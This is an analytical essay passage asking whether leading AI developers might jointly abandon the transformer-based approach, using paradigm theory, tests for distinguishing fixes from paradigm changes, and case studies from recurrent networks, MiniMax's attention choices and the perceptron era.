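# Would AI developers jointly abandon their technical approach? Precedents, incentives and evidence

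## What it means to abandon a technical approach

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, after training on a vast amount of writing and computer code. The companies that train the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all use roughly the same approach. They take the same kind of neural network, train it to predict text, and then train it further by rewarding it for good results. Some critics think this approach is unsafe, and others think it will stop producing better models. Either group might expect the companies to admit this one day and abandon the approach together.

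How likely AI developers are to jointly abandon their technical approach depends a good deal on what counts as abandoning it. Journalists could write that a company "reversed" course if it repaired a faulty training run, halted training for two weeks or gave up language models altogether. To distinguish these cases, we need a concept of a technical approach, and the most useful one comes from the history of science.

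### Paradigms in science and in industry

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, defined a "paradigm" as a scientific achievement that a whole community recognises and that gives its members, for a time, model problems and solutions. The achievement has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival schools and leave them plenty of work to do. Newton's *Opticks* was a paradigm. It taught physicists that light consists of particles, so they looked for the pressure those particles would exert on solid bodies, which the early wave theorists had no reason to look for. People who learn their field from the same examples share its rules and standards and seldom argue about fundamentals.

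Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its broadest sense in the book is a network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work, which Kuhn later renamed the "disciplinary matrix". That sense is probably the closest to what people mean by the current paradigm in AI.

Unsolved problems do not end a paradigm by themselves. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, his theory predicted only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the earth). A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but nobody took them very seriously. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the mathematics used to apply the theory had been wrong and the theory itself could stand. Anyone who had declared Newton refuted in 1740 would have been mistaken, despite having decent evidence.

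Some problems grow into a crisis. Eminent scientists drop other work to attack them, and partial solutions multiply until practitioners no longer agree on what the paradigm is. Kuhn found that a crisis can close in three ways: ordinary work solves the problem, scientists leave it for a later generation, or a rival theory appears and scientists fight over whether to accept it. The old paradigm can be abandoned only in the third case, because scientists declare a theory invalid only when they have another to replace it. Kuhn compared this to manufacturing: "retooling is an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it."

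On Kuhn's account, a change of paradigm needs both a recognised failure and an alternative, so a rival theory alone is not enough. Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun some eighteen centuries before Copernicus. Earth-centred astronomy then had no problem that his idea could have solved, and astronomers passed it over. Copernicus's system was neither simpler nor more accurate than Ptolemy's, but by his time astronomers knew that their existing approach was failing.

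The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to industry in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). He described a technological paradigm as an outlook, a set of procedures, and a definition of which problems matter and what knowledge will solve them. Each paradigm also has its own concept of progress. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, added that a paradigm usually includes a basic artefact that engineers keep modifying. Aeroplane engineers, for example, improved wing load, take-off weight, speed and range along fairly regular paths, which the two economists call trajectories.

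When a technical paradigm changes, the criteria for judging progress tend to change too. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, give the example of electronic components. Engineers who worked on valves, the glass tubes in early radios and computers, cared about heat loss, vacuum, size and reliability. Once solid-state components arrived, heat loss mattered less and small size mattered much more. Dosi and Nelson call any advance along an existing trajectory "normal" progress, however big or fast it is, and reserve the term "radical innovation" for changes of paradigm. Even a startling jump in what AI models can do may therefore be normal progress, though it is easily mistaken for a new approach.

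Kuhn's and Dosi's paradigms differ mainly in who does the judging. Kuhn's paradigm holds a community of scientists together through shared standards for good science, and he set technology apart, with medicine and law, as a field that exists mainly to meet an outside social need. Dosi's paradigm directs an industry's search for improvements, so costs and customers matter from the start. The STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short summary of Dosi's paper, contrasts his theory with two older ones, one in which the market picks a technology from a range of options and one in which technology advances without regard to economic activity. Dosi thought that technical and economic factors shape the outcome together.

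Researchers may conclude that language models are a scientific dead end while AI companies keep selling them because customers pay. A company may also drop an approach that works well if it costs too much. Kuhn argued that scientists who reject a paradigm without accepting another leave science, but a company can abandon its approach without adopting a new one, by closing the product line and putting the money into something else.

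Abandoning a technical approach is harder in practice than it looks, because a developer would also have to give up much of its skill. Cimoli and Dosi stress that firms learn in areas close to what they already do and build on past experience. Much of the knowledge is in people and routines, so a firm given a rival's complete blueprints might still be unable to match the rival's results.

In the AI industry, a technical paradigm is the shared set of methods, measures of progress and assumptions that companies work within when they look for improvements.

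### The approach that leading developers share

The current approach has several layers, and a developer can change one of them without touching the others.

The approach centres on the transformer, a neural network architecture (a way of arranging and connecting the network's parts) that Google researchers published in 2017. It takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words), uses a mechanism called attention to work out how strongly each token bears on the others, and gives a probability for every possible next token. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025), a review of the field at the end of that year, found that the most capable models still used it. Developers who release their models for download had also mostly settled on the same refinements, such as more efficient forms of attention and "mixture-of-experts" layers, in which only part of the network works on each token.

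Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token across a large body of text and code, and after each batch the training software adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. Researchers track the average error, called log-perplexity, on text the model has not seen.

The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which involves setting the model tasks, scoring its results and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the version behind the original ChatGPT of 2022, the scores came from human preferences, which are expensive to collect. The version that dominated 2025 uses "verifiable rewards", where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code works, so developers can train on far more examples.

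A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. It takes time and computing power and often improves accuracy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented a single system that answers some questions quickly and thinks longer about others.

Agents are models that use tools. Software lets the model call a search engine, a calculator or a programming environment, returns the result, and lets the model choose its next step. Raschka attributes much of the recent decline in invented facts to tool use, but this is his impression and he gives no measurements.

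All of this depends on chips and data centres. Training and running a model consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so developers fill warehouses with processors that do many of these multiplications at once. These processors can also run other kinds of neural network. The chips and data centres therefore tie a company to very large neural networks more than to the transformer in particular.

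The layers can differ a great deal in cost. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model made by applying reinforcement learning to an earlier model, V3. Raschka cites an estimate of about $5 million for training V3 and $294,000 for turning it into R1, which is roughly 6% of the V3 figure. The ratio is rough because the V3 figure covers only the computing for the final run, not salaries or failed experiments. Still, the example suggests that a cheap layer can transform a model's behaviour while the expensive one underneath stays in place.

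Developers also shift effort between layers. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, reportedly a much larger model than GPT-4, and many people thought the improvement was too small for the extra training. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, inferred from outside the company that OpenAI then built GPT-5 by taking a smaller model and scaling up the training that comes after pretraining, partly because competitors left it little time (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*). If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 reflected a change of emphasis under time pressure, not the end of ever-larger training runs.

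All this fits Dosi's description rather well, since developers share an artefact, ideas about how to improve it, and measures of progress. The measures are a weak point. Raschka complains of "benchmaxxing", which means chasing scores on standard tests until the scores measure nothing but performance on those tests. His example is Meta's Llama 4, which scored extremely well and then disappointed its users. If an industry's concept of progress comes from its own paradigm, high scores on its own tests cannot establish whether the paradigm is a good one.

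### Five things that "reversal" can mean

The smallest change that gets called abandonment is an implementation fix, which removes a fault but leaves the architecture and training method unchanged. After DeepSeek's success, researchers published a series of corrections to GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm DeepSeek had used for R1. Raschka kept doing the same kind of training, but reports that with some of these corrections in place, bad updates no longer ruined his runs.

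A pause is a halt after which the developer intends to resume the same approach. OpenAI paused some of its training in this way in 2026. Because outsiders cannot observe the developer's intention, they cannot tell at first whether a halt is a pause or permanent.

An addition puts a new stage on top of the old ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the obvious example, but also the one most open to argument. Developers began to care less about predicting text and more about finishing tasks, and a change in how progress is measured is one sign of a new paradigm in Dosi's sense. "Addition" still seems the better word, because developers kept pretraining, the transformer and the data centres, and the new stage is useless without them.

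Developers also drop additions to their approach that fail, and may return to similar ideas later, as part of ordinary research. DeepSeek tried scoring the individual steps of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer, but reported in the R1 paper that the benefit did not justify the extra computing. Later in 2025, it returned to a related idea in a mathematics model, scoring the model's explanations.

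Replacing one layer means swapping out one part of the approach and keeping the rest. The computation needed for ordinary attention grows with the square of a text's length. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 replace much of it with mechanisms called Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, whose computation grows only in proportion to length. Text diffusion would be a bigger change than this partial replacement within the architecture, because a diffusion model drafts a whole passage and refines it in several steps instead of writing one token after another. The largest diffusion model that Raschka knew of at the end of 2025, LLaDA 2.0, had 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and performed about as well as a conventional model with 30 billion. He expected the best models to remain transformers for at least a couple more years, though this is only one well-informed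 practitioner's forecast.

A developer abandons an approach when it stops building new systems on it and moves its money, staff and computing power elsewhere. Around 1990, companies abandoned many of their expert systems, which were programs that ran on hand-written rules. Budgets and hiring are better evidence of abandonment than speeches, because a company can be training its next language model while its chief executive calls such models a dead end.

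A company could conceivably abandon its technical approach without ever announcing it, by replacing one part this year and another the next until little of the original was left and nobody could say when the change had happened.

### Three meanings of "coordinated"

In a coordinated reversal, several leading firms abandon an approach at about the same time. They could do so by explicit agreement, by copying one another, or because a rule binds them all.

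Under an explicit agreement, firms promise each other that they will stop using the approach. Each firm then has to believe that the others are keeping the promise, because a firm that secretly continued would gain from the others' restraint.

Firms may copy a rival's move without any agreement, because it worked or because they are afraid of being left behind. The spread of reasoning models in 2025 looks like an example. OpenAI had already released o1, which reasoned before answering. DeepSeek then published a method for producing similar behaviour, and according to Raschka essentially every major developer released a reasoning model afterwards. Some of them were surely working on one already, so the timing alone does not prove imitation. The firms were also adopting something that made their products better. Whether they would copy a rival that gave up a profitable product is much harder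 to answer, and this episode provides little evidence either way.

A binding rule is different because it also applies to firms that disagree with it. If governments capped the computing power anyone may use to train a model, for example, every firm subject to the cap would have to change its approach.

These routes differ in how much firms have to admit they were wrong. A firm that copies a competitor can present the change as an upgrade, and a firm that obeys a law can still say the law is mistaken. Firms that explicitly agree to give up an approach are the most likely to say publicly that something was wrong with it, but even they might blame circumstances. A joint public admission of error is therefore much less likely than a joint change of course.

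As far as public evidence goes, no leading developer had abandoned the shared approach by early December 2026. Several had paused work, changed how they train their models and called for shared limits.

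## Telling a routine fix from a change of paradigm

Developers change their models all the time, and the name a company gives a change is a poor guide to how deep it goes. There is also no agreed definition of a change of paradigm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, philosophers still dispute whether science has ever had a revolution in Kuhn's strict sense, and what exactly one would be. It is more useful to work out what an outsider would see in a routine fix and in a change of paradigm. Three older ideas, from management research, philosophy and the history of technology, help with this.

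### Parts and the links between them

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) sorts innovations by whether they change the core ideas behind a product's parts and whether they change the links between those parts. Most of its examples are about a company that makes ceiling fans.

| | Core ideas behind the parts stay | Core ideas behind the parts change |
|---|---|---|
| **Links between parts stay** | Incremental: a better blade or a stronger motor | Modular: a digital telephone dial in place of an analogue one |
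| **Links between parts change** | Architectural: a portable fan with the same kinds of parts | Radical: central air conditioning |

The categories differ by degree, and an actual innovation can fall between them. A radical change is easy to recognise. A fan maker that moves into air conditioning, for example, knows it needs people who understand compressors. But an architectural change can look like a minor variation because every part is familiar.

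Kasper Instruments made this mistake. It sold machines that shine light through a patterned mask to print circuits on silicon wafers, and in 1973 it had about half the market for "contact aligners", which press the mask against the wafer. Pressing damages masks, so Kasper added a setting that held the mask slightly above the wafer. Its engineers treated this as a routine extension and only slightly modified the mechanism that set the gap. Previously, the gap had mattered only while the operator aligned the mask and wafer, but now it had to be exact during exposure, which depended on how the mechanism interacted with the rest of the machine.

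When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed processing errors, because these had been the main cause of trouble with its older machines. When Canon brought out an aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism, a team at Kasper examined it and concluded that it was a copy of Kasper's own machine. Canon took 67% of sales of this type of machine up to 1986. Kasper took 8% and left the industry in 1981.

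Henderson and Clark also mention manufacturing trouble and rapid changes of top management at Kasper. They picked this industry partly because it offered several such episodes, so their study cannot show how often an architectural change ruins a firm. But skilled engineers evidently can mistake a new architecture for a small variation, so even an honest developer's statement that it has made a minor fix is fairly weak evidence.

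### When repairs are a bad sign

The grid shows how much changed, but not whether anything was wrong with the old design. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos worked on that problem around 1970.

According to Lakatos, scientists work in research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of a few claims its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions they adjust whenever a prediction fails. Kuhn had noticed the same habit in people who defend a theory against anomalies, and Lakatos did not think it was bad in itself. He called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures that have already happened.

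Nineteenth-century astronomers twice proposed an unseen planet to reconcile Newton's theory of gravity with observations. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where such a planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury also strayed. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a different theory of gravity.

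In AI, the hard core is probably the belief that large neural networks keep improving if developers give them more data, more computing power and well-chosen feedback. The type of attention, the mix of training text and the reward formula belong to the protective belt. A developer that repairs a fault and correctly predicts what else will improve is doing better than one that needs a new explanation for every failure.

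Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme. He thought it might recover, so he allowed scientists to stay with it as long as they admitted the risk. Paul Feyerabend objected that scientists can't use a standard without a deadline to decide when to quit. His objection seems right to anyone who has to decide soon. Signs of degeneration are only part of the evidence for whether to quit.

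### Leaving a technology that still works

In the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn traces discovery back to an anomaly, an observation that violates the expectations set by a paradigm. Engineers sometimes switch to a different technology before anything has gone wrong. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant attributed this to a "presumptive anomaly", which occurs when the current technology works but scientific theory implies that it will fail under future conditions or that a very different system would do much better.

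His example was the jet engine. Propeller aircraft were working well around 1930 and getting faster every year. Aerodynamic theory implied that a well-shaped aeroplane could go much faster, but that propellers would lose efficiency as their blade tips neared the speed of sound. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany began work on jet engines while ordinary aircraft were still well short of that limit.

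The amount of computation attention requires is a possible presumptive anomaly in AI. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a personal blog post by Dubach, cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that this computation must grow with the square of the text's length. The proof depends on a conjecture in the theory of computation that many specialists accept but nobody has proved. It also predicts heavy computation, which is a less serious problem than a breakdown, and developers can supply the computation or use attention in fewer layers. Dubach also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that somebody will find a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on the networks before them.

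Someone who waits for AI models to fail visibly could miss a change of paradigm, because money and staff might move to a new approach while the old models are still setting records.

### Six tests

| Test | Under a fix | Under a change of paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| What does the developer keep? | The architecture, the training method and the measures of progress | Few of these, and it judges progress by new measures |
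| Does the fault return after repair? | It stays away, including in the next and larger model | It returns, perhaps in another form, and each repair covers only the latest failure |
| Do firms with different implementations share it? | One firm has it and others do not | Firms with separately written code and different data all report it |
| Does it grow with capability? | It shrinks or stays level as models improve | It gets worse as models improve |
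| Do budgets, hiring and hardware orders move? | A small team works on alternatives | Most new training runs, senior hires and orders serve another approach |
| Does the firm give up something costly to regain? | It could go back within weeks | It breaks up teams, cancels products or ends supply contracts |

The tests on recurrence, sharing and growth concern the fault, while the others concern what the developer does. The two sets can give different results, because a firm may keep an approach that has a deep fault, or leave one that has no serious fault for a cheaper alternative.

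Kasper's story shows that the test of what is kept needs more than a list of familiar parts. One should also check whether the parts now depend on each other in new ways. By this test, the turn to reasoning models in 2024 was an addition to the existing approach.

A shared fault does not necessarily come from the shared architecture. AI developers train their models on much of the same public text, read the same papers and buy similar chips. If five companies' models produce the same false quotation, the cause may be a web page that all five used in training. Comparing companies is most informative when they differ in everything except the suspected part.

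Growth in bad behavior is hard to measure because people give better models harder jobs. A model that works alone for ten hours has more chances to do something bad than one that answers a single question, so the number of incidents could rise while the rate per task falls. A fair comparison would involve giving models of several sizes the same tasks.

Firms tend to hedge, which makes their budgets and hiring harder to interpret. In June 2026, Transformer's newsletter *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that OpenAI had hired Noam Shazeer to work on new AI architectures. The hire is notable because Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, but it is only one hire, and a company that expected to use transformers for another decade might well make it. Chip orders are even weaker evidence, since the same chips can run other large neural networks.

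A costly sacrifice is the hardest sign of a paradigm change to fake. Cancelling products that engineers have spent years on is expensive, and Intel did this with processors in 2004. A developer that is only pausing will try to keep its specialists and contracts because it expects to need them again.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose a developer announces that it has scrapped a training run and is rethinking its methods. A reader initially puts the odds that it is abandoning its approach at 1 to 19, a probability of 5%. The figure is illustrative, but a low starting point is reasonable. Gwern, an independent writer, keeps a bibliography of attempts to make attention more efficient going back to 2018, and at the end of 2025 the most capable models were still transformers.

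Each observation then has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the developer is abandoning the approach, divided by the probability of seeing it if the developer is only fixing something or pausing. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The percentages below are invented, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

| Observation | If abandoning | If fixing or pausing | Ratio | Odds afterwards |
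|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault returns after two repairs | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 19 (14%) |
| A rival with separately written code reports the same fault | 50% | 25% | 2 | 6 to 19 (24%) |
| Most of the developer's new training runs use another approach | 40% | 5% | 8 | 48 to 19 (72%) |

The move of resources accounts for most of the rise in the probability. If instead a year went by and the new training runs all used the old approach, the likelihood ratio would be 60% divided by 95%, or about 0.63, and the probability would drop from 24% to about 17%.

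This multiplication is valid only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis, and they seldom are. A fault that comes back is more likely to be deep, and rivals are more likely to share a deep fault, whether or not developers abandon their approach. Once the fault has returned, the likelihood ratio for the rival's report may therefore be only 1.2. The final odds would then be 28.8 to 19, a probability of about 60%.

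The sources may also overlap. If three newspapers report the three observations but all rely on the same anonymous employee, the reader has only one piece of evidence. With a ratio of 4 for that employee's account, the probability would be about 17%. Reports about AI companies often trace back to a single leak or blog post, so I expect counting one source several times to be a more common error than misjudging an individual ratio.

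### The move from recurrent networks to transformers

Before 2017, most language software used recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps what it has read in a fixed-size memory. Early words tend to fade from this memory. The network also has to finish processing each word before it starts the next, which wastes the capacity of chips designed to do many calculations at once.

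Researchers had spent years trying to stop recurrent networks from losing earlier information. The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, has gates that control what its memory keeps. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention, which let a translation network use every word of the original sentence. In 2017 "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, which kept attention and removed recurrence.

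Recurrent networks were hardly in crisis when researchers left them for the transformer. *Attention & Transformers*, a set of university lecture slides, gives English–French scores on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. In 2014, the older statistical method scored 33.3 and a group of five recurrent networks scored 34.8. By 2016, Google's recurrent networks with attention scored about 41, and the transformer reached 41.8 the following year. The transformer led by more on English–German, about two points, and needed much less computing to train. Researchers left a technology that was still improving, so Constant's account fits the episode better than Kuhn's.

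Judged by what researchers kept, the change looked modest. They went on using attention, word vectors, the same method of adjusting a network's numbers, the same chips and, at first, the same translation scores. In Henderson and Clark's grid, the change was mostly architectural, with one core idea removed. In *Podcast episode*, Potts (2022) interviewed Sasha Rush, a Cornell Tech researcher who had been building translation software in 2017. Rush remembered that the transformer was obviously useful for translation right away, but he did not think he could have foreseen how important it would become elsewhere.

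The tests on the fault give a clearer answer. Gates and attention had reduced the fading, but no repair had removed the waiting. Every recurrent network had to wait, however it was implemented, because each step needs the result of the one before. The disadvantage also grew with scale. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted the early part of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on the later part.

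Resources moved to transformers faster in research than in products. OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT, both from 2018, were transformers, but in 2020 Google's engineers described a version of Google Translate in which a transformer read the original text and a recurrent network still wrote the translation. The change required very little sacrifice, since the chips and data were as useful as before and anyone could still train a recurrent network.

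For language processing this was a change of paradigm, even though it fails the test of costly sacrifice and no company had to say it had been wrong. For someone whose paradigm is neural networks in general, it replaced one layer. Anyone using the tests therefore has to say first which approach they are asking about. Timing matters too, since an observer at the end of 2017 had little more than translation scores to go on, and the evidence on scale took about three years to arrive.

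### MiniMax goes back to full attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax said publicly that one of its earlier choices had a drawback. Its M1 model, released in June 2025, used a hybrid design. Most layers used Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing every token with every other. The rest used full attention. In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, which used full attention in every layer.

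In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained why the company had returned to full attention. He wrote that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, and small-scale experiments confirmed this. At larger scale, the hybrid had clear deficits in "multi-hop" reasoning, which requires connecting several separate facts. The team built a substitute measure for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. They had not tested whether the measure would still track real performance in an even larger model.

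Linear attention also had practical problems. It was far more sensitive to rounding in the arithmetic, and the team had run into serious precision problems during M1's reinforcement learning. The software for running it was less mature. It also had to work with techniques that reduce the computation full attention needs in practice, such as storing the processed form of a conversation so that the model need not process it again. MiniMax had replaced one component and found that the change disrupted its links to many others. Henderson and Clark describe a similar problem at a carmaker in the 1970s. Its engineers used their usual methods to design a bonnet in a new lightweight steel, and the bonnet shook with the engine.

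Scholak (2025) wrote in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that within days of MiniMax's post, people online had decided efficient attention was dead, which MiniMax had never claimed. Scholak's team was betting heavily on hybrid designs, so he had a reason to hope otherwise, but he read the post correctly. The version MiniMax (2025) published under its own name says the company is "always working on" efficient attention.

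The tests support Scholak's reading:

- **What MiniMax kept.** It kept the transformer, pretraining, reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts layers. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, found several of M2's design decisions fairly conventional taken one by one.
- **Return after repair.** The reasoning deficit went away on the substitute measure. Whether it would have come back at a larger size is unknown.
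- **Other firms.** Qwen, Kimi and NVIDIA kept building hybrids with related mechanisms, so they either did not have the fault or thought they could live with it.
- **Growth.** The deficit was invisible in small models and plain in a larger one. This is the one result that suggests a deep fault, and the fault would lie in the hybrid and not in the transformer.
- **Resources.** Sun describes continuing research on efficient attention and gives no sign that the company moved its main effort away from language models.
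- **Sacrifice.** MiniMax gave up some speed on long texts. It could regain this with a later model, and the reinforcement-learning run for M1 had cost only about $535,000 in rented computing by the developer's own estimate, as systems-analysis.ru reports. Pretraining would have cost more.

M2 was also smaller than M1. M1 had 456 billion parameters, about 46 billion of them active for each token, while LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives 230 billion and 10 billion for M2. Comparing the two released models therefore cannot isolate the effect of attention. Sun's account of the internal experiments is better evidence, though nobody outside the company has checked it.

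The return to full attention was also short. In May 2026 VentureBeat reported that MiniMax's next series, M3, would use a new sparse attention mechanism. Sparse attention still compares tokens directly, but only a selection of them, so this was not a return to M1's design. Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), a community article about a diagram from MiniMax's head of research and development, repeats the company's claim that the new mechanism reads input 9.7 times faster and writes output 15.6 times faster for texts of a million tokens. Declaring efficient attention dead in October 2025 would have been premature, since the same company took it up again about seven months later.

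### Wording a claim so that it can be settled

People who argue about the end of the transformer often disagree about what would count as its end. Two researchers tried to avoid this with a public wager. Jonathan Frankle bet that transformers would still lead on 1 January 2027, and Sasha Rush bet that they would not. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market about the wager, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still has the best results on that date in "most benchmarked tasks" that involve processing language.

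Rush took the "no" side because he was interested in S4, a state-space model that carries information forward in a running memory, somewhat like a recurrent network. He told Potts in October 2022 that he expected to lose. Very large models need years of planning, so developers avoid risky changes. Chip makers also build for the design that already works, which makes it even harder for other designs to compete. Rush described his side as a bet on scientific exploration as much as on the technology.

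The wager was still open in early December 2026, with less than a month to run, and Frankle was the favourite. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, his side stood at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a forecasting question with the same date, stood at 98% in October 2025, up from 90% that February on an earlier copy of Metaculus. Only 19 people had forecast there. The gap is large for two nearly identical questions, and uncertainty about the wording may explain part of it.

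The main difficulty is defining "transformer-like". Traders on Manifold asked about hybrids but got no firm ruling, though one reported that Rush would count a mixture of experts as a transformer if the experts were transformers. When Potts raised diffusion models, Rush said he would have to talk to Frankle about whether a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks counted. "Most benchmarked tasks" is also vague because nobody has listed the tasks. The leading developers publish little about how their best models are built, so the judges may have to guess.

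Another market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, has a sharper definition. A model counts as a transformer if attention layers do most of the passing of information between tokens. But the definition includes linear attention, and some researchers regard state-space models as a special case of linear attention. On that reading, the market might resolve to "yes" even if the first AGI were the kind of model Rush had in mind.

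A claim that can be settled needs named firms, an observable act, a threshold, a date and an agreed source of evidence. One example is that by 31 December 2028, at least three of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI will have released a flagship language model in which full or sparse attention does less than half of the mixing between tokens, according to the developer's own technical documents. If the documents do not contain the answer, the claim counts as false. This rule is slightly unfair to anyone betting on change, but without it a developer could leave the bet unsettled indefinitely by withholding the details.

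This covers only the architecture. A joint public reversal would also require that the firms stop new training runs on the old approach within, say, six months of each other, and that each sign a statement saying it is giving up the approach.

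## How AI research gave up earlier approaches

AI researchers have abandoned technical approaches before. Most were academics, and none had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so their history is an imperfect guide to what OpenAI or Google would do. But it shows what has persuaded people in this field to abandon an approach, and whether they said so at the time.

### Perceptrons

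Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published his first important papers on the perceptron in 1958. A perceptron is a simple neural network that learns to sort images. His team's hardware version, the Mark 1, had a square "retina" of 400 light sensors, 512 association units, each receiving signals from up to 40 sensors, and 8 output units. Each output unit multiplied every incoming signal by a number called a weight, added up the results and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. Whenever the machine gave a wrong answer, the training procedure adjusted the weights. Rosenblatt claimed, correctly, that this procedure would eventually find a set of weights that sorted all the training examples, if such a set existed.

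In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran reconstructed what happened next from publications and interviews with the people involved. The US Office of Naval Research paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron project and announced it at a press conference in Washington in July 1958. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer, and in 97 of 100 trials it correctly reported whether a square was on the left or the right. The New York Times wrote that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt told the paper that later perceptrons would recognise people and, after one more difficult step, translate speech instantly.

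The demonstration was more modest than the coverage suggested. The simulated perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped on the retina, so it had learned where the square was without learning anything about squares in general. Rosenblatt freely admitted such limits in his technical work, and he complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But some of the excitement came from Rosenblatt himself, who wrote in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine capable of having original ideas.

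Marvin Minsky of MIT thought perceptrons were a waste of time. He had worked on neural networks himself, with little success, and had become a leader of symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge as symbols and give the computer rules for manipulating them. People who attended conferences around 1960 remembered him and Rosenblatt arguing in public. From about 1963, Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert worked out what perceptrons could and could not compute, and they published the results in 1969 in the book *Perceptrons*.

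The best-known limitation concerns "exclusive or", usually shortened to XOR. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a single output unit receives the inputs x₁ and x₂ directly, with weights w₁ and w₂, and switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. To compute XOR, it has to satisfy four conditions:

| Inputs | The unit must be | So the weights must satisfy |
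|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | off | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 and 0 | on | w₁ > t |
| 0 and 1 | on | w₂ > t |
| 1 and 1 | off | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the conditions for the two mixed inputs gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is zero or more, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t. This contradicts the condition for two 1s. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot succeed.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit receives both inputs with a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives both inputs with a weight of 1 and the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2. If only one input is 1, the total is 1 and the output switches on. If both are 1, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output stays off.

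Minsky and Papert's theorems covered much more than this toy case. A perceptron was supposed to combine many pieces of local evidence, so they assumed that each association unit received input from only a small part of the retina. They proved that a perceptron cannot compute whether the number of dark points is odd or even unless at least one association unit receives input from the whole retina. XOR is the two-point version of this problem. They also proved that determining whether a figure is in one piece requires some units to receive input from more and more points as the retina grows. An ordinary computer program solves both problems easily by going through the points one at a time.

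These proofs applied to perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. For networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert offered only their "intuitive judgement" that the extension would be "sterile", and they invited others to prove them wrong. Perceptron researchers already knew that hidden units would help, but they had no good procedure for training them. When a one-layer network gives a wrong answer, it is fairly obvious which weights to change, but when a network has hidden units, it is hard to know which of them caused the mistake.

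Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. This is a reasonable defence of a model of human vision, but a poor one of a machine meant to be useful. He also objected that Minsky and Papert had treated the one-layer machine as the final design, while perceptron researchers regarded it as a temporary step. Block turned out to be right about this, but in 1970 he could only say that the larger networks looked promising.

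Two neural network groups left the field before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969, which doesn't quite fit the common claim that the book killed neural network research. Bernard Widrow, who led one of the main groups, moved to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems in the mid-1960s. The Stanford Research Institute group gave up its neural network project when the funding ran out in 1966, and then built Shakey, a robot that used symbolic methods. The book may still have had some influence, because many of its arguments were already circulating by the mid-1960s.

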